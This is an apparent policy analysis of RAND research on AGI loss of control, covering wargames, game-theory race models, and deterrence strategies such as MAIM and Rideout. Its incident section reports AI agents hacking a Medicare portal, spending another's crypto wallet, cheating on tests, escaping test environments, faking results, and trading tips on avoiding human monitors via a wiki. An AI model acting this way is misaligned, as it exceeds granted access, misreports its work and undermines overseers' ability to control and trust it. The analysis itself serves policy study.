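Participants in every run wanted the government to be able to shut down selected vehicles, robots and control systems, but thought its current ability to do this was poor. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, many of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might disable a switch that relied on software. Participants in two runs worried about security and civil rights. A remote switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would attract hackers, and a government could misuse it against protesters.

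Participants also wanted a way to quickly analyze unfamiliar AI models and cyberattacks. This would help the government trace an attack and look for weaknesses in the agents. Much of the relevant expertise is in AI companies, so participants weren't sure whether the government should build its own team or arrange to borrow the companies' experts.

RAND's list of requested capabilities also includes:

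- options for deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis
- ways to attack a rogue agent
- secure communications
- backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China for discussing rogue agents

Participants considered options for attacking the agents that ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer (2025) later concluded in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so planning ahead and prevention matter most.

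Everyone's plans in the second turn relied on coordinating with companies and other governments, but secure communications came up in only one of the four runs. Participants in that run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The number of groups that raise an idea is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and four runs may not be enough to find every important idea.

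Participants also wanted plans for communicating with the public, but disagreed about what to tell people. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defense. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. A useful plan would at least list which machines people should unplug and which they should leave alone.

In a framework published in May 2026, Bloom and colleagues found extensive work on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

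### How real incidents compare

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Most happened in May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make an unauthorized payment during a test. Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* describes another, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of major developers' agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

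The incident closest to RAND's scenario took place in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get nonpublic data from one government agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved public and nonpublic data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

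The fictional agents do harm on a far larger scale than the real ones did. They kill people, disrupt power and water, and spread around the world. The agent in Australia read files it shouldn't have. Even the Hugging Face incident, which was much more serious, involved stolen passwords and data at a few companies.

Whether these incidents count as a loss of control depends on the definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), uses the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Hugging Face incident arguably meets this definition. Under a second definition, loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. The incident doesn't meet that one,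 because OpenAI could still stop its agents. The agents in Robot Insurgency meet both definitions.

Attribution was also much easier in the real cases, at least for OpenAI. The agents ran on its computers, so it had records of what they did and often of their reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Those records showed that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The officials in Robot Insurgency have no such records and can only guess at the agents' motives.

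Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to an almost abandoned German programming wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers had to rebuild the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to the company came to the site. A rogue agent trying to hide its origin would presumably avoid such usernames.

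Yet the Australian government took far longer to learn the truth than the officials in RAND's scenario, who get their answer in a week. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but didn't notify the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email was sent.

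The rapid analysis team that RAND's participants wanted would not have helped the government trace the attack faster, because the government didn't know there had been an attack. In Robot Insurgency, 26 deaths make the crisis obvious. The real incidents suggest that a government may first need to find out that an agent has misbehaved, and that the developer may be the only one who can inform the government.

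## How loss of control is weighed against state rivalry

RAND takes loss of control seriously, but most of its AGI work is about competition between the United States and China. This balance matters because the two dangers can require opposite policies, as the disagreements in Two Moonshots showed.

### What each document does with loss of control

In 2023, Pavel and colleagues set aside loss of control and concentrated on which countries might gain power. They wrote that governments would need new rules "regardless of whether AI poses an existential risk to humanity". In testimony in 2025, Mitre gave loss of control more prominence, as the extreme case of one of the five problems. Three of the other four (wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability) are mainly about rivalry between states.

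RAND chose a different cause for the crisis in each exercise, so loss of control causes the crisis in Robot Insurgency but is at most a background worry in Two Moonshots.

The July 2025 report on the eight futures is harder to classify. In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues write that the challenge of alignment "underlies all scenarios", but its role varies a lot between them.

| Future | What happens with alignment |
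|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Policymakers and developers manage the risk |
| Cold War 2 | Rivalry hinders cooperation on safety, so catastrophic failures become more likely |
| The Wild Frontier | Some developers ignore safety, and systems malfunction |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to the treaty, and doubts about reliability continue |
| The New '90s | Alignment succeeds |
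| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI is "inherently loyal" |
| The AGI Coup | Alignment and oversight both fail |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Alignment plays no part in the story |

Misalignment is the main cause of one future and contributes to the danger in three others. In three more futures, Pavel and colleagues assume that misalignment is not a problem, though they call this "a significant assumption" in the coalition future.

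The phrase "underlies all scenarios" is still right in one sense, because alignment could fail in any future with AGI. If it failed in The New '90s, for example, the American AGI might take the power that the scenario gives to the United States. The AGI Coup therefore also describes how several of the other futures could go wrong.

### Why counting scenarios doesn't measure priority

Loss of control belongs to one of five problems in one RAND document and is the subject of one of eight stories in another. Those fractions mostly reflect how the researchers divided up the subject, rather than how much attention RAND gives to loss of control. The grid of futures has eight cells, and each needed a story. If Mitre had merged wonder weapons with instability, which overlap a good deal, loss of control would have belonged to one problem in four without becoming any more important.

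Counting also ignores probability and harm. Suppose a war over AGI has a 5% chance of happening and would do 20 units of harm, while an AGI takeover has a 2% chance and would do 100. The expected harm is 1 unit from the war and 2 from the takeover, so by this measure the takeover deserves more attention even though it is less likely. If the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%, its expected harm falls to 0.5 units and the war deserves more. The report on the eight futures gives no probabilities, so readers can't use it to tell which risk deserves more attention.

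A better test of priority is whether RAND's advice would change if loss of control became much more or less likely. RAND's two mathematical models of the race allow this test, while the list of problems and the eight futures hardly do. Each model includes a shared danger whose size can change what the players should do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Both models start from the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray each other, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent.

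Betrayal is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Mutual betrayal is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. People who apply the story to AGI treat racing as betrayal and restraint as silence. Whether the comparison works depends on the payoffs.

### RAND's 2025 model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

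The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff *A*. The second receives *B*, because it can still adopt the technology. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, below 50%. If at least one country accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

The table gives each country's expected payoff if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The numbers are illustrative and aren't RAND's.

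| Situation | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether the rival accelerates (50 rather than 26) or not (74 rather than 60). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if neither did.

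When *c* is 40, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline should do the same, since it gets 60 instead of 44. But a country whose rival accelerates should still accelerate, since it gets 20 instead of −4. There are now two equilibria, one where both countries keep to the baseline and one where both accelerate. Economists call this a coordination game, in which the countries' problem is to settle on the better equilibrium.

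The switch happens when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 24 in this example. That is much less than the 80 points between coming first and second, because accelerating raises a country's chance of being first only from 50% to 80%. If cutting safety work barely speeds up development, *x* is close to 50% and even a small shared danger makes restraint an equilibrium. How much safety work actually slows development is therefore as important as the gap between coming first and second.

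The model limits how much loss of control can matter, because one accelerating country triggers the whole penalty and a second adds no danger. If *c* were 1,000, a country with an accelerating rival would get −964 by holding back and −940 by accelerating too, so it should accelerate however great the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

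Both countries also lose *c* if one accelerates but the more careful country reaches AGI first. This makes sense if haste leads to war along the way, but less sense if the danger is a misaligned AGI, because the hasty country never finishes building it. If they lose *c* only when an accelerating country wins, then with the numbers above, accelerating alone stops being worthwhile when *c* passes 30, and matching an accelerating rival when *c* passes 120. Above 120, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

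### When the race lasts for many rounds

Countries adjust their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If it does not arrive, the countries collect a return from ordinary progress in AI and choose their pace again. The game ends when AGI arrives.

Repeating the game can support restraint because a country that cheats today may suffer for it later. In one version, called a grim trigger, both countries keep to the baseline until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for the rest of the game.

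Suppose *c* is 10, as in the first case above. In each round without AGI, mutual restraint earns each country 5, mutual acceleration earns 3, and a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, continued restraint adds 45 points to the basic payoff of 60, while cheating adds about 22. If the chance is 50%, restraint adds 5 and cheating adds 6.5. The threat of punishment deters cheating when AGI is far away but not when it is close, because the game may well end before the punishment does much harm.

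This result is worrying because AI is advancing quickly. The model keeps the chance of AGI arriving constant, but in reality both countries might see it rising and want to accelerate first. An agreement would then be easiest to reach while AGI still seems distant and few leaders feel any urgency.

The result also requires restraint to be more beneficial than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives. It might be, if haste wastes money or causes accidents that turn the public against AI. But if faster development brings more useful products, acceleration could be more beneficial before AGI as well, and the grim trigger would be a much weaker deterrent.

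Punishment only works if countries can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues want ways to verify what each side is doing. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals accepted restraint because they recognized a shared danger. However, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing the convention.

### Root's model of sabotage

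Root, writing in June 2026, models a harsher contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice in the single-round game. Each country would rather damage its rival than risk being the only one damaged.

Sabotage and acceleration can look equally competitive but affect the risk of losing control of AI differently. Two countries that accelerate reach AGI sooner and with less safety work. Sabotaging each other might delay AGI, which could give researchers more time, but attacks on data centers could also damage the systems that monitor AI.

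Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each one strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the 2025 model, if a wonder weapon raised the value of being first from 100 to 200, the shared cost needed for restraint would rise from 24 to 54. Preemption gives each state a reason to attack early, because it fears that a rival will attack before its own project is finished.

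The finding on repeated play and the 2025 model, in which repetition can help, can both be right even though they seem to conflict, because the effect of repetition depends on what happens between rounds. A country can punish its rival in a later round only if it still has the means. If one round can give the rival a decisive weapon, or if each act of sabotage provokes another, repetition increases the risk of disaster.

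Only the last version of Root's model offers much hope of cooperation. It adds existential and systemic risks, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, that accumulate over time, so a danger that seems tolerable in any one year can become large. For example, a 2% annual chance of catastrophe becomes about 18% over ten years. If both governments took the cumulative risk seriously, they might have reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI.

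Shared danger is thus the main reason to cooperate in both models, and rivalry is the obstacle. Loss of control therefore matters more than the number of scenarios suggests.

### A worked example

The following illustration, which is not RAND's, changes one assumption of the 2025 model so that each country that accelerates adds to the danger. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, leading alone 10, trailing −10, and a mutual race 0. Each accelerating country also lowers both countries' payoffs by *h*, the expected harm it adds from loss of control. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

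| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −10 − *h*, 10 − *h* |
| **The United States accelerates** | 10 − *h*, −10 − *h* | −2*h*, −2*h* |

If China holds back, the United States gains by accelerating as long as 10 − *h* is more than 3, so *h* must be below 7. If China accelerates, the United States does better by joining in as long as −2*h* is more than −10 − *h*, so *h* must be below 10. The same is true for China. This gives three results:

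- When *h* is below 7, accelerating is dominant.
- When *h* is between 7 and 10, both mutual restraint and a mutual race are equilibria.
- When *h* is above 10, restraint is dominant.

The lowest range includes some terrible outcomes. When *h* is 6, both countries race and each expects to lose 12, although each would have gained 3 if both had held back. They race anyway because each would do even worse by stopping alone.

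Trust matters when *h* is between 7 and 10. At 8, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At 9, a one-in-three chance is enough. Inspections could therefore make a large difference in this range. Below 7, a country would want to accelerate even if it could see its rival holding back. Above 10, it should hold back whether or not it trusts its rival.

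To turn *h* into a probability, suppose losing control would lower each country's payoff by 100. An *h* of 7 then means that each accelerating country adds seven percentage points to the chance of losing control.

### Critics of the prisoner's dilemma

Boris Babic and Brian Wong also think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong comparison. In Fortune (2026), they compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will. This is a coordination game, like the middle range of the worked example. The stag stands partly for preventing mistakes, such as an escalation neither side wants.

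*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt. In its model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. If a country does build it, there is some chance that people lose control and everyone suffers a catastrophe. That chance must exceed *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

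The essay partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, whose argument it quotes. Ash thinks nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, and a country that loses the race cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The essay's formula gives 50% only if the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction or permanent loss of control.

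However, Ash's point about retaliation still matters. In the essay's basic model, as in RAND's, a country should race if it expects its rival to. A second racer adds no danger, because the danger comes only from the winner's AI. A commenter on the essay also notes that some people might place enormous value on winning, for instance because they expect superintelligence to cure aging. Leaders who thought this way would accept more danger.

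Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* and call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. In their worked example, restraint is rational without any trust only when *h* is above 10. When *h* is between 7 and 10, it also depends on what each government expects the other to do.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the two countries are accelerating despite acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, people facing extreme uncertainty should usually wait and learn more. Tan models the race as a contest in which each side fears that the other will move first, and counts existential risk as part of the loss from failure. An article for the Lowy Institute describes the "suicide region" as a zone in which both governments know the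 technology is unsafe but fear a rival's success more. In the worked example, this region exists whenever *h* is above zero but below 7.

### Where the models are weakest

Both RAND models treat the United States and China as single decision-makers. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country can set the pace for its companies, but in the United States the companies largely set their own pace. Companies also bear only a small part of the harm they might cause. If a company in the worked example received the same rewards but counted only a tenth of *h*, racing would remain its dominant choice until *h* reached 70. An agreement between governments would achieve little unless each government could also restrain its own companies.

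In the models, the two countries also gain equally from reaching AGI first, although China seems to put more weight on adopting AI widely. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints as well as government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. China might therefore lose less by reaching AGI second, and it might be more willing to accept limits on frontier development while resisting limits on adoption.

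The assumption that both sides know the payoffs is even less realistic. Suppose both governments privately put *h* at 8, but each thinks the other puts it at 5. Each expects the other to race, and so races too, since losing 16 is better than losing 18, even though both would have been content with restraint. A government could help prevent this by publicly explaining its fears and making some sacrifice to show that it meant them. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models unequal actors with imperfect information and proposes cryptographic verification so that they don't have to rely on voluntary compliance.

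The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows *h*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who have both put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. But *h* depends on how much acceleration adds to that chance, which could be much less than the total. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% with a race and 19% without one should be very worried about AI, but has only a weak reason to slow down. The reason is stronger for a person who thinks the chances are 5% and 1%, even though that person is less worried overall.

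The models also define restraint differently, which limits how far they can be compared. In the LessWrong essay, restraint means not building superintelligence, which removes the whole danger. In RAND's 2025 model, AGI arrives either way, and restraint only makes its development more careful. An estimate of the total chance of catastrophe therefore fits the essay's model reasonably well but is too high for RAND's.

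Another problem is that RAND's *c* combines misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Rivalry therefore appears in both the prize for being first and the danger of trying, and a high *c* could reflect fear of war with China as easily as fear of misaligned AI. The model shows how shared danger affects a race, but not how much of that danger comes from loss of control.

### The case for putting rivalry first

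A country can't deal with loss of control on its own if its rival keeps racing. In the worked example, a country that holds back while the other accelerates suffers the expected harm and also falls behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes the usual case for racing but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. On this view, reducing the rivalry has to come first because it makes restraint possible.

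If governments feel less threatened, developers may have more time for safety work. Predd and colleagues offer a version of this argument when they call for a stable security architecture. The argument also fits the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence*, which reports research whose main finding is that competition can make the race less safe.

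Rivalry could also lead to war even if AGI never works, whereas a loss of control that threatened governments would require abilities that no AI system has shown.

These are good reasons to put a lot of effort into relations with China, but weaker reasons to try to win the race. In RAND's collection with Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. That might be true if ending the race quickly avoided a long period of uncertainty, but a faster race also leaves less time to discover that a system is unsafe.

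*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who makes a more direct case for winning. He argues that a rival only months behind could stay behind permanently, so a treaty would be very unstable if the race were close. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense when the rivals are level, because both can then get powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them.

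In a close race, an agreement could be worth more to each side because each has a good chance of losing, but a small amount of cheating could also decide the outcome. This makes verification more important and suggests that governments should start developing it before they are ready to sign an agreement.

### The case for putting loss of control first

Bauschard argues that the value of winning depends on being able to control what one has built. He directs this point at Amodei, who has argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger while also warning that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. If a lead were worth 10, a 30% chance of losing control would reduce its expected value to 7,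 before counting any harm from the loss of control.

A permanent loss of control would also leave no chance to correct the mistake. A country that falls behind may be able to catch up, find allies or negotiate. A lead in superintelligence could be permanent too, as Aschenbrenner would argue, but the defeated country's people might still be alive and share some of the benefits. A misaligned AI might have no reason to leave them anything.

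Loss of control would remain a problem even if China abandoned AI. American companies would still compete with one another, and better relations with Beijing wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The US government also has large institutions that study China and prepare for war, but much less experience with uncontrolled AI, so additional spending may achieve more on loss of control.

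The case for slowing down also has a weakness, because even a tiny probability of catastrophe can appear to justify any policy if the imagined catastrophe is bad enough. The case needs evidence that slowing down would substantially reduce the danger and that developers would use the extra time well.

Rivalry probably deserves more of diplomats' time than loss of control does, because no agreement on dangerous AI can work without China. But loss of control should have more influence on how fast the United States develops AI, because it affects whether a lead is worth having. RAND could ask AI experts and China specialists to estimate separately how much acceleration raises the chance of losing control and the chance of war. The answers would vary widely, but readers could put them into the models and see which disagreements change the recommended policy.

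## Strategies for a stable transition to AGI

RAND researchers, and outside experts they commissioned, have proposed ways for the United States and China to avoid a war or a catastrophic accident as AGI approaches. Several of these proposals respond to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an idea from outside RAND.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that countries can deter one another from seeking world domination through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve it.

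The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that a country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it can control the system. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control, and everyone is at risk if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, whether by secretly sabotaging a training run, launching a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bombing a data center. A government that expects this may decide not to pursue superintelligence. MAIM is thus meant to reduce the danger from both wonder weapons and loss of control.

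Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the argument as a forecast of what frightened governments will do. The argument is also a recommendation, because Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make the threats more orderly. The Center for AI Safety's summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* lists clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centers built away from cities. Root's finding that sabotage is the dominant choice in a single-round race partly supports the forecast but doesn't suggest the result would be stable.

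### Whether the threat would work

In an early critique, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the most advanced projects depend on huge, hot data centers that are hard to hide, on laboratories with lax security, and on fragile supply chains for chips. Both sides may be right, since interrupting one training run is much easier than ending a national program. A country that keeps backups could restart within months.

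The RAND critics also pointed out that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and sees a 60% chance of successful sabotage. Continuing is still worth 40 on average, before expenses, while giving up is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage won't deter the government unless sabotage does additional harm.

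Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by aiming the threat at the most dangerous methods. They single out "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If slower research under human supervision is worth 50 and nobody sabotages it, the government in the example should choose it over a risky project worth 40. But the government would have to trust its rivals not to sabotage the slower project, and to avoid recursion themselves.

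They would also have to recognize when a country had crossed the line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. The policy researcher David Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would bring retaliation.

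The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a rival would have to infer from outside a data center that its researchers had stopped making the decisions. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a country begins a dangerous recursion, and that its rival's spies would detect 90% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 5% of other years. Almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and each could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

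Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments would have reason to fear a rival's progress either way, but those that have prepared to attack and said they will may find it harder to hold back. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also concludes that the current proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

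The most persuasive part of the reply is about what MAIM might lead to. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce. They hope the threat of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, and say MAIM only needs to hold for some years until a more verifiable arrangement replaces it. On this view, sabotage would eventually become the penalty for breaking an agreement, which is easier to justify than an attack based on a guess.

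### Mazarr's alternative

In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It starts from a different expectation, that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps over a long period, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. For instance, an AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to test it.

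If so, no single moment would give one country complete dominance, and there would be no moment at which bombing a data center would save its rival. Mazarr expects a growing series of separate dangers instead, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that escapes control. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. The strategy has four elements:

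- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new capabilities.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI progress, and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers this the most important element.

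Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it depends on each side being ready to strike first. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that it couldn't destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Resilience is meant to recreate that condition, because a country that can absorb an attack and respond is a poor target.

The strategy doesn't rely solely on the promise not to attack, which Mazarr acknowledges would be easy to break. The investment element may be a bigger problem, because Chinese leaders can't easily tell whether the United States wants to avoid falling behind or to win, and they may speed up in either case.

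The strategy also depends heavily on progress being gradual. Mazarr thinks leaders will probably see that progress is gradual and stay calm, but concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change their behavior. Resilience would still soften the shock, but it would help less if one country's AI improved so quickly that defenses designed a year earlier no longer mattered.

### AGI Rideout

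In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning or slowing the race to AGI. It aims to keep as many options open as possible, however the technology develops.

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate. American bombers in the early 1950s relied on a limited number of bases, and a RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many of the bombers on the ground. The United States later put missiles in submarines and hardened silos. A surprise attack then made much less sense, and a president who received an uncertain warning could wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

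Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack would do little to stop American progress. They also want the United States to develop countermeasures quickly when an adversary finds a new military use for AI, so that the adversary's advantage would be smaller and shorter-lived. Both measures would reduce the reward for striking first and give American leaders less reason to panic if China seems to be ahead.

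*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, lists five assumptions behind the opposite strategy of sprinting to AGI: the United States will reach AGI first, benefit quickly, avoid a preventive attack, keep its advantage, and cope with the disruption at home. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one third. Rideout is attractive because it doesn't require all five.

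The review also calls Rideout inconsistent, saying that Frelinger and Mueller doubt spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI, but want a new intelligence center to spot dangerous military uses of AI early. This criticism seems too harsh. A new weapon may be easier to observe than how close a laboratory is to AGI. A false alarm is also less dangerous under Rideout, where it wastes money on an unnecessary defense, than under MAIM, where it could start a war.

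The review is more convincing on cost and perception. Companies would have to duplicate equipment and tighten security during a fierce commercial race, and they have little reason to pay for protection against a war. Chinese leaders might also interpret stronger defenses as preparation for a breakout. Protecting American data centers would make them less attractive targets, but China could still threaten Taiwan, and it would still have the fear of falling behind that leads it to use force in Mushroom Cloud Computing.

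### If a lead became permanent

The most serious objection to Rideout is that AI could improve itself. A missile that survives an attack is still dangerous even if the enemy has built a thousand more, while an AI system that survives may soon be useless against a rival's newer one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that AGI's first-mover advantage is so large that the logic of nuclear deterrence no longer applies, and that each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other does.

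Suppose two countries are six months apart and AI capability, on some useful measure, doubles every 12 months. The leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up research. After 18 months the leader is twice as capable as the follower. Four and a half months later it is more than four times as capable, although the follower is still only six months behind.

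The lead is permanent only if the leader can use those six months to stop the follower, or if the follower can never make the same improvements. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data could slow the leader down, and the follower might copy what the leader has learned. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats both temporary and self-reinforcing advantages as possible, and offers a framework for telling them apart. Rideout would probably work well if the advantage is temporary, but if it reinforces itself, resilience might only delay defeat.

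But even a country that has lost the AI race for good may be able to defend itself. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in the essay collection that RAND and Perry World House published in September 2025. He writes that nuclear weapons changed war from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade.

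AGI would have to enable a nearly perfect first strike or defense to change this. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would need thousands of steps to go right and couldn't test the whole plan beforehand. A defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or choose a missile's path at random. Even if missile defense became perfect, a country could smuggle nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities.

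This is a good reason to doubt that the winner of the race could conquer everyone else, but some of the remedies are frightening. Smuggled bombs would be hard to guard, and their discovery could start a war. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. The argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. Even a country that stayed safe from invasion throughout the transition could end up like North Korea, far poorer than its rivals.

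Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon's premise because they think a country with superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can settle this with current evidence. If Fearon is right, the case for both a crash program and preventive sabotage is much weaker. He would put more effort into stopping individuals and small groups from using AGI to make biological weapons or spread distrust.

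Timing is another weakness in the nuclear analogy. The United States and the Soviet Union took well over a decade to build forces that could reliably survive a first strike, and they came close to war more than once during that time. RAND has warned that there won't be as long to adapt to AGI, so governments may need to build the parts of a security system in advance.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

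Another contributor to the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. Countries in this position often assume the worst and treat each other's defensive steps as threats. Kreps cites the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI.

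She also hopes AGI will help leaders avoid mistakes. It could simulate how a blockade might affect an adversary's domestic politics, for example, or warn that a planned exercise would look like an attack. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but use shared rules for testing them. If rivals got similar forecasts, they might misread each other less.

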